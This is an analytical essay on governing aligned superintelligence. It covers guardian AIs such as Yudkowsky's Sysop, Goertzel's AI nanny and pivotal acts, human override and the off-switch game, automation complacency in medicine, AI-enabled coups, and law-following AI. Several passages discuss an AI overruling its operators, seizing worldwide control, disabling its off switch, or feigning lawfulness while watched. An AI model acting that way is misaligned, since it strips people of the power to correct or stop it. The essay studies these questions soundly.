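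Such a monitor is only as reliable as the records it receives. A laboratory could give it false records or do dangerous work in an unmonitored building. Checking the laboratory's records against its suppliers' would make this harder, for instance by revealing that the laboratory had received more chemicals than it had logged.

False alarms are another problem, because someone has to investigate them. If ten laboratories out of a million are making weapons, and a monitor catches nearly all of them but wrongly flags one innocent laboratory in 1,000, it will raise about 1,010 alarms, of which only about 1% will be real. Investigators who opened every flagged laboratory's files would expose the secrets of about 1,000 innocent ones. They could start with a less intrusive step, such as having a second, different AI review the same records under seal, and open the files only if that AI also flagged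 the laboratory.

The greatest danger comes from whoever chooses what the monitor looks for. A president could secretly add the opposition's campaign plans to a list of forbidden documents. The system would then find the president's opponents while protecting everyone else's privacy, and because the list is secret, the public might never know. If the health agency received reports of matches, an employee there could add a rival company's product to learn who was working on it.

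One protection is to divide control of the list among several independent bodies, such as a court, a scientific academy and a foreign government. Each could hold part of the agency's key, so that nobody could add an entry unless they all agreed. They could also publish how many entries the list has and how many alarms it has produced, which would make a sudden search for thousands of dissidents hard to hide. A value-aligned AI could refuse to look for dissidents, while an instruction-following one would look for whatever its commanders had approved. Dividing the key does little good if the same president can replace the judges and the scientists, so including a foreign government may be worth the diplomatic difficulty.

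## One guardian AI for the whole world

Thousands of separate organisations running filters, software repairs and monitors will leave gaps, such as a laboratory that refuses every inspection. A guardian AI is a single aligned AI with the power to stop dangerous acts anywhere. It could close those gaps, but it would also hold more power than any government ever has.

### The Sysop Scenario

"Sysop" is short for system operator, the person who runs a shared computer. The computer's operating system lets each program use its own memory but stops it from altering another program's. In 2001 Yudkowsky imagined an AI that would do much the same for all the matter in the Solar System, and eventually all of human space. People would control their own minds, bodies and property, and the AI would step in only when someone tried to harm someone else.

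In Yudkowsky's example, someone who disliked interference might hardly notice the AI. They could reshape any matter they owned, but if they tried to turn it into a laser aimed at someone else's house, they would get an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky admitted that this sounded like a child's fantasy, but used it to show that an all-powerful AI doesn't have to meddle.

The AI would first develop nanotechnology by the fastest route, make itself the Sysop, and spread tiny machines across the Earth. It would then let each person either stay on Earth as they were or become an upload, a mind running on a computer, and receive an equal share of the Solar System. Communities might run "Sysop skins", their own rules on top of the AI's. But nobody could opt out of the AI's rules, even on Earth, where it would keep watch in case someone attacked their neighbours or built a conscious AI at home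 to torment it.

### Two arguments for a Sysop

Yudkowsky was partly responding to *Diaspora*, a novel by Greg Egan in which countless independent communities of uploads live in peace. Yudkowsky asked why the peace would last.

Suppose each new superintelligence founds a community with its own values. Most of these communities are good, and a few are bad but keep to themselves. Eventually one attacks and destroys everyone who isn't already protected by another superintelligence's impregnable defences. Yudkowsky compares this to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up. If each new superintelligence had a one in 52 chance of being an attacker, there would be about an even chance that at least one of the first 36 would attack.

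Even if alignment is solved, a careless laboratory could still build a misaligned AI, or an owner could order an obedient one to attack. But the argument for a single guardian assumes that the existing superintelligences can't stop a newcomer in time. They might be able to if they have had years longer to grow. The Sysop would rely on the same kind of head start.

The other argument concerns what Yudkowsky calls a "hell polis", an imagined community whose rulers torture conscious beings behind impenetrable defences. A Sysop wouldn't have to break in to rescue the victims, because it would already be running underneath the community and could refuse to carry out the torture.

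The deck of cards is most worrying if attack is easy, and the hell polis is most worrying if defence is perfect. A third possibility is that a community can hold off any one attacker but not all its neighbours together. The neighbours could then defeat an aggressor or free a hell polis without needing a Sysop, provided they agreed to act.

Yudkowsky thought a Friendly AI would choose a Sysop only if it predicted good results, not as a matter of moral principle, and that its programmers would have no part in the decision. The AI would choose many independent civilisations instead if it found that no single entity could be trusted with so much power, or that the frustration of people who hated living under a Sysop would outweigh the suffering in hell polises.

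### Singletons, nannies and pivotal acts

A Sysop is one example of a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major features of its territory, such as taxation. It could be an AI, a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another and punish everyone else.

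All singletons can solve global coordination problems. For example, they can stop arms races or prevent a race to settle space that uses up the resources everyone wants. Bostrom thinks that life originating on Earth will probably form a singleton eventually, but adds that it could be good, bad or neutral. The concept specifies only who has the final say.

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2011) proposed a more limited guardian. The AI nanny would be smarter than people, perhaps by as much as people are smarter than apes, but would not rapidly improve itself. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. Its goals would include ending disease and scarcity, preventing technologies that threatened its work, and avoiding anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would have to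 hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary.

The nanny is meant to give people time to work out how to create a much greater intelligence safely. Goertzel argues that technology can't be stopped, that it lets people do more and more damage with fewer resources, and that human regulators can't keep up. A permanent halt would also be undesirable. (A later version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, does consider a nanny that prevents such an intelligence forever.)

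Goertzel also assumes a nanny would be much easier to build than a self-improving AI that stays friendly. According to the wiki article *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon replied that a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the same problems. If alignment has already succeeded, this dispute and the main reason for limiting the nanny's intelligence matter much less. The time limit would still be useful, because people might align an AI with values they later regret.

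A pivotal act is an action rather than a ruler. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines it as one that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Curing cancer wouldn't qualify, because it wouldn't affect who builds the next superintelligence. One possible pivotal act is to upload fifty researchers and run them 10,000 times faster, which would give each of them about 27 years a day to work on alignment. Another is to stop anyone from creating a hostile superintelligence, perhaps by destroying the chips that rival projects need.

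Arbital also uses the deck of cards, but its red aces are good superintelligences and its black aces are bad ones. Slowing the deal by 1% isn't pivotal, because the same cards will still come up. A joker that prevented anyone from drawing another ace would end the game, and a card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would transform it.

An AI that acts to stop rivals may become a guardian anyway. A commenter on *Pivotal acts might not be what you think they are* pointed out that if an AI melted all the specialised chips, people would make more. The AI would have to keep melting them while angry owners tried to stop it, and people would eventually need a way to turn it off so they could build something better.

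| Proposal | What it needs | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Sysop | A superintelligence with good values and control over matter everywhere | Possibly forever |
| Singleton | Any agency, human or AI, strong enough to defeat every challenger | Possibly forever |
| AI nanny | A moderately superhuman AI, worldwide surveillance, and either the consent of the major governments or the power to overrule them | Up to 200 years |
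| Pivotal act | An AI that can carry out one decisive task | Briefly, unless someone has to keep enforcing the result |

### What Yudkowsky kept and dropped

Within three years, Yudkowsky had stopped treating individual freedom as the right starting point. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that the first superintelligence should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act only where those wishes agreed, and would need less agreement to prevent something than to make it happen.

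Yudkowsky had been a "protected memory" libertarian, who wanted to rule out even the smallest effect on a person without their consent. By 2004 he thought this would probably destroy much of what makes us human. It would also be hard to undo. Humanity could later choose strict individual rights, but if programmers built them in from the start, people would have no collective way to change them.

Yudkowsky still hoped that an AI would set a few background rules instead of managing people's lives. His 2008 post *What I Think, If Not Why* describes an ideal superintelligence that sets up a world with better rules, fades into the background, and vanishes when people no longer need it. But he would not program this ideal into an AI, because it was only his own opinion. The ideal also has a gap, because once the guardian vanishes, something else has to stop the next attacker.

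*Free to Optimize*, another of Yudkowsky's posts, explains why fixed rules might be better than constant help. Suppose an AI wants you to have at least $1,000,000 and predicts that you will earn $999,750, so it gives you the missing $250. Although this gift is small, your work made no difference to the result, because the AI would have given you the whole million if you had earned nothing. You would have had more control over your life if it had simply given you $1,000,000 and left you alone, because every dollar you earned would have added to your total, which would have come to $1,999,750.

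One reader doubted that good rules could be as simple as gravity. Rules about what is good for people might be so complicated that only an intelligent being could apply them, and people might find it easier to deal with something like a person. Someone replied that people can predict a judge because the judge thinks in similar ways to them, but a mind much smarter than ours would be harder to predict.

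By 2022 Yudkowsky was asking for much less. *AGI Ruin* accepts the goal of building an AI that carries out a single pivotal engineering task. But the same essay argues that an AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, a point that *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* quotes with approval. The blog post *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025) says Yudkowsky now wants no AI at all. The 2022 retreat came from pessimism about alignment, so it is little evidence of whether a guardian would work once alignment had succeeded.

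### Hard cases

A virologist is assembling parts of a deadly virus to make a vaccine, and the first forty steps are the same as for a weapon. Ordinary police might have to stop her early because they might not arrive in time if they waited. A Sysop could block only the step that would complete the weapon, so she could finish the vaccine without interference.

A guardian AI works only if it knows which steps are dangerous. Suppose a physicist plans a new kind of particle collision, and the guardian estimates a one in a billion chance that it will destroy the Earth. With about eight billion people alive, that is eight deaths on average, and vastly more if future generations count. A guardian that gave future generations full weight might forbid nearly every truly new experiment, and people might never learn which ones were harmless. It could suggest safer tests first, or move the work to another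 star system, but the physicist might die before seeing the result.

Suppose a chemist works out in her head how to make a poison that could kill everyone in a city. A guardian that blocks only acts can leave her alone. It could even let her publish the recipe, because it would stop anyone from using it. This is an advantage over an AI that only keeps dangerous discoveries secret, since any refusal to share information might be a clue.

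But if the guardian retires after 200 years, or fails for a day, anyone who has read the recipe could use it. A temporary guardian therefore has more reason to police ideas than a permanent one. Goertzel's nanny might be tempted to do so, though it would have to consider whether most people would object.

A powerful enough uploaded mind could imagine a victim in such detail that the victim became conscious, so even a private thought might hurt someone. Yudkowsky discusses a similar worry about an AI that predicts people by simulating them. A guardian would have to look inside minds to stop this kind of torture, so it couldn't promise both to prevent all cruelty and to leave all thoughts private.

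Conflicts between two people's freedoms are harder still. Suppose an astronomer wants a dark sky and her neighbour wants a floodlit garden. Light crosses the boundary, so letting each control their own property doesn't settle the conflict. A superintelligence might solve this with a screen that stops the light at the fence. No similar fix would help if they both wanted the same original painting, or if one wanted the other's company and the other wanted to be left alone.

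Children are the most difficult example. An infant has wishes but no plan to become an adult. Yudkowsky feared that an AI serving only the infant's wishes might turn it into a strange "super-infant" while its parents looked on in horror. Most people would probably want to override the infant's wishes, but Yudkowsky admitted that a later civilisation might disagree.

Population growth raises the same difficulty. If uploads can copy themselves freely, equal shares of the Solar System could soon shrink to almost nothing. In 2001 Yudkowsky suggested requiring anyone who creates a person to give that person enough computing power to live on. The rule is sensible, but it protects other people's shares by stopping poor uploads from having children. A guardian that blocks only harm therefore has to decide who owns what, who counts as a person and which effects count as harm. A superintelligence could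 predict the results of each answer, but people who agreed on all the results might still prefer different answers.

### Objections to a single guardian

One fault in a single guardian would affect everyone. Bostrom points out that when one country goes bad today, others can overtake it, invade it, take in its refugees or inspire its reformers. Under a bad singleton (a single power governing the whole world), no independent country would be left to do this. He adds that a good singleton could deliberately keep many different societies within it. These would be useful as experiments and examples, but they couldn't overrule a faulty guardian. Yudkowsky argues that separate societies protect one another only while failures stay contained, and that an aggressor with a superintelligence wouldn't stay within its own borders.

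A mistaken value could also become permanent. Bostrom thinks a singleton with good enough surveillance might be stable forever. Yudkowsky expected that if he listed ten basic rights, he would get at least three wrong. Goertzel would tell his AI nanny to stay open to the possibility that it had misunderstood its goals, but concedes that it could misunderstand this instruction too. Yudkowsky's 2004 plan would let the AI rewrite or remove itself if people would want that on reflection.

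Yudkowsky also considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted future before the AI started and answer only yes or no. The judge could prevent a horror but might also reject a good future for being strange. A white American from 1800 who saw the United States in 2000 might have been appalled by interracial marriage. The judge also couldn't stop problems that nobody had predicted. A commenter on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* pointed out that the inventors of the industrial revolution didn't foresee climate change, and concluded that people must always be able to change an AI's values. That would be safer if people were wise, but a tyrant could change the values too.

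Establishing the guardian may start a war. Herd expects that early AGIs wouldn't have miraculous weapons and would have to hack rival projects, then monitor everyone to prevent new ones. The attempt could fail or escalate to a nuclear conflict. A government might accept a 10% chance of such a war to end a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe, since waiting about ten and a half years would carry the same risk. But its rivals could make the same calculation and strike first.

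Even planning for a guardian AI could be dangerous. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that a company that plans to shut down its rivals by force will frighten them into racing. It will also attract staff who distrust outsiders and may act rashly once they have power. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* adds that other laboratories would hurry to carry out pivotal acts of their own.

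Critch proposes instead that a company show neutral outsiders what its AI can do, so that they support regulation. Critch accepts that humanity should have ways to destroy dangerous AI hardware in an emergency, but thinks AI companies shouldn't be the ones planning to use them. Seeking regulation is a good answer if governments can agree in time. If one government refuses, the others still have to choose between using force and letting it go ahead.

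An AI with good values might not be willing to use that force. Another comment on Herd's essay described the dilemma. If most people opposed a ban on rival AIs, a conscientious AI might refuse to fight them, and then it couldn't enforce the ban. If it did fight them, they would no longer think it was good.

Many people would call any guardian a tyrant. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* says that when Yudkowsky gave a talk about the Sysop to five people around 2001, they objected that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. The economist Robin Hanson later told Yudkowsky that many people would see an attempt to build an AI to take over the world as an act of war against them, however fair its values were. Yudkowsky replied that dividing a pie equally is different from grabbing all of it.

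That reply defends the motive but doesn't justify acting without consent. People may reasonably object when a stranger divides their pie, even into equal slices. Goertzel, who dislikes bosses and bureaucracies, compares the nanny to government, which he finds offensive but necessary because life without it would be worse. But citizens can sometimes vote out a government or move abroad, and they could do neither under a Sysop.

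Yudkowsky and Goertzel both argue that power corrupts people because evolution rewarded its abuse, and that other kinds of minds need not share this tendency. If the AI is aligned, they are probably right about its motives. But some people would object to the guardian's power even if it never misused it, because a slave whose master never gives an order is still a slave. A guardian that followed instructions would be worse, because power could corrupt the people who commanded it.

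### Several guardians

People could instead build several guardians that check one another. Suppose there are five, each with an independent 10% chance of having bad values, and they can act only by majority vote. The chance that at least three are bad is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single guardian. Majority voting would also help the virologist and the physicist. If each guardian wrongly objected to 5% of harmless experiments, independently of the others, a majority would block about 0.1%. If any one guardian could veto an experiment, about 23% would be blocked.

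These figures hold only if the guardians make mistakes independently. If half of each guardian's 10% risk comes from a mistake that all five share, such as a popular but false moral theory, the chance of a bad majority is at least 5%. Guardians built by different teams using different methods might share fewer mistakes, but they might also disagree more often about hard cases such as the infant, where nobody can say which of them is wrong.

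The good guardians also have to be able to restrain a bad one. If whoever strikes first wins, a single bad guardian can defeat the other four. There is a 41% chance that at least one of the five is bad, so in that case five guardians are about four times as dangerous as one. Five are safer than one only if the others can withstand a surprise attack by any one of them, for instance because each can inspect the others' computers and none controls enough factories to win alone.

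Herd places some hope in a small number of AGI owners with similar values carrying out a pivotal act together. The group must also stop newcomers, because each new project would bring another chance of disaster. Herd suggests that the owners could watch for new projects through an encrypted system that protects privacy, if one is possible. A joint effort would be less likely to start a war than a seizure of power by one company or country, and more people might accept it.

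Several guardians that enforce a common rule on themselves and everyone else form a singleton by Bostrom's definition, much as the branches of one government do. They could keep most of the benefits of a single guardian and reduce the danger from a fault in any one of them. But people who object to having no way out would have the same objection to this arrangement, and the guardians would enforce a wrong rule as firmly as a single guardian would.

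## Who may overrule the AI

Somebody has to be able to overrule an aligned superintelligence when it enforces a wrong rule, but that person can also overrule it when it is right. For example, a tired dam operator could dismiss the AI's warning and open the gates, drowning campers downstream. If nobody could overrule the AI, the operator couldn't make that mistake, but nobody could step in if the AI misjudged how fast the reservoir was filling and kept the gates shut until the dam burst.

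An instruction-following AI lets people make the final decision, while a value-aligned AI may overrule them. Developers who choose between the two are therefore also choosing whether human errors or the AI's errors will go uncorrected.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when a machine has a reason to let people stop it. A robot whose only goal is to do what is best for a human is considering an action. The action's value to the human is U, a number the robot doesn't know. The robot can act at once, which produces U, switch itself off, which produces 0, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action, producing U, or presses the off switch, producing 0.

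Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the human always knows which case it is, waiting is worth 6, because the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving the switch alone. More generally, the paper's main theorem is that if the human chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way.

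The gain shrinks as human judgement gets worse. If the human is wrong a fifth of the time, waiting is worth only 4, and the gain falls to 2. If the human is wrong two fifths of the time, the gain disappears. When the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve, the gain is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the robot's belief, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human reverses the robot's best guess. E[π′] measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as its true value rises. The gain rises with the robot's uncertainty and falls when the human's choices have little to do with the action's value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. A toddler can't judge whether the car is driving badly, so the car shouldn't give the toddler a button that stops it.

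A superintelligence might have better judgment than adults, just as adults have better judgment than toddlers. If a good action helps as much as a bad one harms, an AI benefits from deferring to a human only when the human errs less often than it does. An AI that errs in 0.1% of cases would therefore gain nothing by deferring to people who err in 1%.

The answer changes when a mistake would do far more harm than a success would do good. Suppose an action has a 99.9% chance of gaining 1 and a 0.1% chance of losing 1,000. Acting without asking has an expected value slightly below zero. Asking a human who errs 1% of the time raises it to about 0.98, because the human blocks 99% of the disasters and only 1% of the good actions. So an AI can have a strong reason to check with someone much less reliable than itself before a potentially ruinous action, provided that person's mistakes are unrelated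 to its own.

Developers can't solve the problem by making the AI as uncertain as possible, because an AI with more doubt than the evidence justifies becomes less useful. This loss grows with the number of actions the AI can choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also finds that the robot's uncertainty must be balanced with the human's rationality. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human is only partly rational, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

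The game also makes two assumptions that matter for a superintelligence. The first is that the robot can learn what the human wants only from whether the human presses the switch. An AI with other sources of information might disable the switch, study what the human wants, and then decide for itself. The second is that success means satisfying the human's wishes, so an operator who wants to flood the campsite counts as perfectly rational.

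### A thousand grave decisions

Suppose a government faces 1,000 grave decisions, such as whether to release a new organism, and could approve a catastrophe by mistake in any of them. People deciding alone would do so in 1% of cases, or 10 times, while the AI deciding alone would do so in 0.1% of cases, or once.

If the AI advises and people decide, it will warn them about nearly all of their 10 mistakes. If they override half of these warnings, about 5 catastrophes follow. If the AI decides alone, the expected number of catastrophes is 1. If both must approve every action, and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of 0.1% of cases, so the expected number is 0.01.

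People with the final say would do as well as the AI alone only if they overrode no more than one correct warning in ten and also caught the AI's own mistake. If they always trusted the AI when it gave no warning, there would be roughly one more catastrophe.

Requiring both people and the AI to agree looks like the best rule only when the danger comes from acting, as it does in these cases. In other cases the danger comes from failing to act, such as when an engineered virus has escaped and airports must close that day. Suppose that in 1,000 such emergencies, people wrongly refuse to act in 1% and the AI in 0.1%. If either can block the action, about 11 catastrophes follow.

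| Who decides | Catastrophes when acting is the danger | Catastrophes when failing to act is the danger |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 10 | 10 |
| People, overriding half of the AI's correct advice | about 5 | about 5 |
| The AI alone | 1 | 1 |
| Both must agree to act | 0.01 | about 11 |
| Either may act without the other | about 11 | 0.01 |

With these error rates, requiring agreement is more dangerous than leaving everything to the AI if more than about 9% of grave decisions are emergencies. A sensible compromise would require agreement for irreversible acts and let either party take protective steps that are easy to reverse, such as pausing a software release. Either party could probably also close the airports for a day. Bombing a laboratory that may be about to release a virus would still require agreement because it is irreversible, even though it is urgent.

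A slow answer can do as much harm as a refusal. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the Cuban missile crisis at ten times its actual speed, so that it lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks."

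Some emergencies leave no time for people to respond. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial control rooms and aircraft cockpits, argues that a process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, however expensive, and that the process shouldn't be built if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable. People can still influence an automatic response by approving its rules beforehand. For example, they might authorise the AI to disconnect, for up to an hour, any computer that is spreading an attack, and require it to ask before doing more.

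### Whether people would still be able to judge

The figure of 0.01 depends on people judging each proposal for themselves. Bainbridge worried mainly that automation makes people worse at this. Designers automate what they can and leave people to supervise the machine and take over when it fails. But skills fade without practice, so a formerly expert operator may be clumsy by then. Taking over also demands more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong.

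Attention fades much faster. According to research that Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people can keep watching for a rare event for only about half an hour. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

Recent medical studies show similar problems. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The effect in hospitals may be smaller, because the experimenters made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, far more than a real system would, and no patient's health was at stake.

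If people caught a superintelligence's mistakes only 20% of the time, requiring both to agree would allow 0.8 catastrophes in the first set of 1,000 decisions instead of 0.01. That is hardly better than letting the AI decide alone, and the public might wrongly believe that people were a strong second check.

People can also miss a danger because the AI doesn't flag it. In another experiment, ten breast-screening specialists read 60 examinations with and without an AI. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI had missed was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors.

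Doctors don't always accept good advice, either. In a trial with 50 physicians, those who could consult the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult diagnostic cases, and those who couldn't scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why physicians who used the model scored so much lower than the model alone. They may have asked it the wrong questions or rejected correct suggestions.

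The evidence on lasting loss of skill is mixed. At four Polish centres, 19 experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced an AI detector, and in 22.4% of those they did without it in the three months after. Sánchez points out that a change in the patients or the season might explain the fall.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after the use of such a detector. It found no significant loss of skill. Experienced doctors found larger polyps in 28.3% of procedures before using the AI and in 27.2% after losing it. Inexperienced doctors did better while they had the AI, but kept no clear benefit afterwards. The results for the experienced group are still statistically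 compatible with a fall of about five percentage points, so a real loss is possible.

The doctors in these studies had learned to work without AI, but supervisors of a superintelligence might never have made a grave decision unaided. Bainbridge had a similar worry about automated factories, which relied on former manual operators whose skills later generations wouldn't have.

To keep operators in practice, Bainbridge suggested giving them a short period of manual control in each shift or training them on simulators, although no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Officials could similarly practise by deciding simulated cases alone and then comparing their answers with the AI's. In real cases, they could record their own view before they see its advice. Slipping deliberately bad proposals in among the real ones might keep reviewers alert, but it could also make them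 distrust the AI. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing how often a computer fails because operators would stop trusting it.

Bainbridge called it an "impossible task" for an operator to check the decisions of a computer that was installed because it decides better than the operator. Practice can't solve this problem, and people supervising a superintelligence would face it too. They probably couldn't check its prediction of how an engineered mosquito would affect a rainforest, but they could say whether they would accept losing a species of bird to eliminate malaria. Human vetoes are therefore most useful on questions about what people want. Even on those questions, the AI has to describe the consequences honestly and in terms people understand, which an aligned AI should do.

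### When the person in charge is the danger

A president who orders a superintelligence to cancel an election is misusing it deliberately, so a warning would not help. If the president can overrule the AI, the AI provides no protection against the president.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could help one person or a small group seize a country. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could give its systems a secret loyalty that remains when other people, including the armed forces, use them. Or a small group could keep the best AI to itself and use its abilities in strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to outmanoeuvre everyone else.

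Obedient AI removes the need for human helpers, who are often the weak point of a coup. Suppose a plot needs 300 officials, and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that none of them does is about 5%. If copies of one obedient AI do the same jobs, none of them will expose the plot. Aligning the AI better with its commander would make it more reliable in carrying out the coup.

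The report recommends checking AI systems for secret loyalties, giving several parties access to the most capable systems, and buying AI for critical government work from several independent suppliers. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip industry across democratic countries. These measures could stop one person from gaining control of every important system, but each system would still need some reason to refuse an illegal order.

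In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose AI that serves its owner loyally but refuses to break the law for that owner, especially core constitutional and criminal law. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would harm its owner's interests. A henchman might drive carefully while delivering drugs, because a speeding ticket could expose the shipment. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) draws on the legal duties of human agents and similarly concludes that an AI should be loyal to its user except when that would break the law.

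The case for law-following AI is strongest in government. An official who receives an illegal order may refuse out of conscience or fear of prison, and O'Keefe and colleagues think an AI built to obey even illegal orders would lack both motives. They give the example of a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's sight. In the United States, the prisoner could sue the warden. If an AI ran the prison and did the same, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the AI isn't legally a person and the state may be immune. It would be much better if the AI refused to stop the medicine.

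O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, argue that democratically enacted law is a more legitimate constraint on an AI than the moral values its developer gives it. Laws are also usually more precise than moral principles, and courts can settle disputes about what a law requires. Having the AI follow the law would partly resolve the override dilemma, because people could still correct the AI by changing the law or winning a court case, but a president couldn't do so just by giving an order.

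The protection a law-following AI offers is only as good as the law and the courts. A president who controls the legislature could pass a law that postpones elections, then appoint judges who uphold it. A law-following AI might then help enforce it, while a value-aligned AI could still refuse. But changing the law takes time and usually happens in public, so opponents would have a chance to organise.

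Even if the courts are honest, the AI faces difficult choices. The workshop report raises the questions of whether it should follow a law's literal words or its purpose, and how strictly it should obey. People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits. The AI may also have to act before any court has ruled, perhaps by predicting what the court would decide. If a president declares an emergency and claims untested powers, a wrong prediction could lead the AI to help a coup or obstruct a lawful response to an attack.

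*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) warns that an AI may pretend to obey the law while people are watching. Successful alignment should remove this danger, as long as the developers aligned the AI with the law and not just with its owner. But alignment doesn't stop an owner from replacing the AI with a more obedient one. Courts or other independent bodies would have to be able to check which model the government is running, and the AI would have to refuse to help its owner evade those checks.

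*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes work on such questions as an emerging field called legal alignment, and considers it naive to assume that the legal system will simply adapt to superintelligence. If a government waits to adapt its legal system until its leader controls a superintelligence, the leader may no longer have to obey the courts.

A country could also separate the power to command an AI from the power to stop it. A president might be able to give it lawful orders, while a court and the legislature could jointly halt it. This limits what any one person can do, but halting the AI is dangerous. If it is guarding against engineered viruses, attackers would benefit from any shutdown and might try to deceive the court into ordering one. The power to halt the AI might therefore apply to one activity at a time, so that judges could stop it from monitoring journalists without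 stopping it from screening DNA orders.

### How much risk the AI should accept

People may want to overrule an aligned AI even when its predictions are correct, because they disagree about how much danger is acceptable. Suppose the AI has developed a treatment that would prevent half of all deaths, about 30 million a year. The treatment has a one in 10,000 chance of eventually killing everyone through its side effects, and another year of tests would remove that danger.

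Waiting would lose about 30 million lives. Releasing the treatment now would lose 800,000 on average, one ten-thousandth of the world's eight billion people. An AI that counts only people alive today should release it. If a trillion people would otherwise live in the future, the same risk means another 100 million lives lost on average, so an AI that gives them equal weight should wait. The two AIs disagree even though they know the same facts and are both trying to help.

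An aligned superintelligence might accept a small risk of human extinction in return for some benefit, much as a skier accepts a small chance of hitting a tree in return for an enjoyable holiday, and it could be unlucky. Most people consider the skier's choice reasonable, but the skier has chosen the risk and is mostly risking one life, whereas the AI would be risking everyone's.

Maximising the average outcome can lead an AI to take much worse gambles. Suppose it can repeatedly take a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the value of the future and a 49% chance of destroying it. Each bet raises the expected value by 2%, so an AI that maximises only expected value will keep accepting. After ten bets, the expected value is 22% higher, but the chance that any future remains is only about one in 800. Such an AI is also vulnerable to "Pascal's mugging", in which someone promises a reward so enormous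 that even a minuscule chance of getting it seems to justify almost any sacrifice.

Refusing every risk is no better, because delay is also risky. If an engineered plague is spreading, an AI that withholds a vaccine until it is certain the vaccine is safe may let the plague kill everyone.

People could instead limit the total risk from all the AI's decisions. For example, they might let it add no more than a one in a million chance of existential catastrophe per year, or about 1% over 10,000 years. The AI could use the whole allowance on one important project or divide it among a thousand projects with a one in a billion risk each. It would need permission to exceed the limit, except perhaps when waiting would clearly be more dangerous.

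The limit has to allow for mistakes in the AI's calculations. Suppose one in 10,000 of its risk estimates contains a serious error, and the true chance of catastrophe in those cases is 1%. A project that the AI rates at one in a billion then carries a risk of about one in a million, a thousand times higher. Castle Bravo's designers also made a precise prediction, which was wrong because they had misunderstood one ingredient. An AI that ignored the possibility of such errors could exceed its limit many times over while its records showed that it had complied.

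People can't easily check whether a risk is one in a billion or one in a million, but they can say what benefits would make it worth taking. An AI that is unsure of their answer has the same reason to ask as the robot in the off-switch game. People will disagree, though, and a catastrophe would also affect those who refused. A single country could vote to release the treatment at once and endanger the whole world. If the AI waited for everyone to agree, it would probably never release the treatment.
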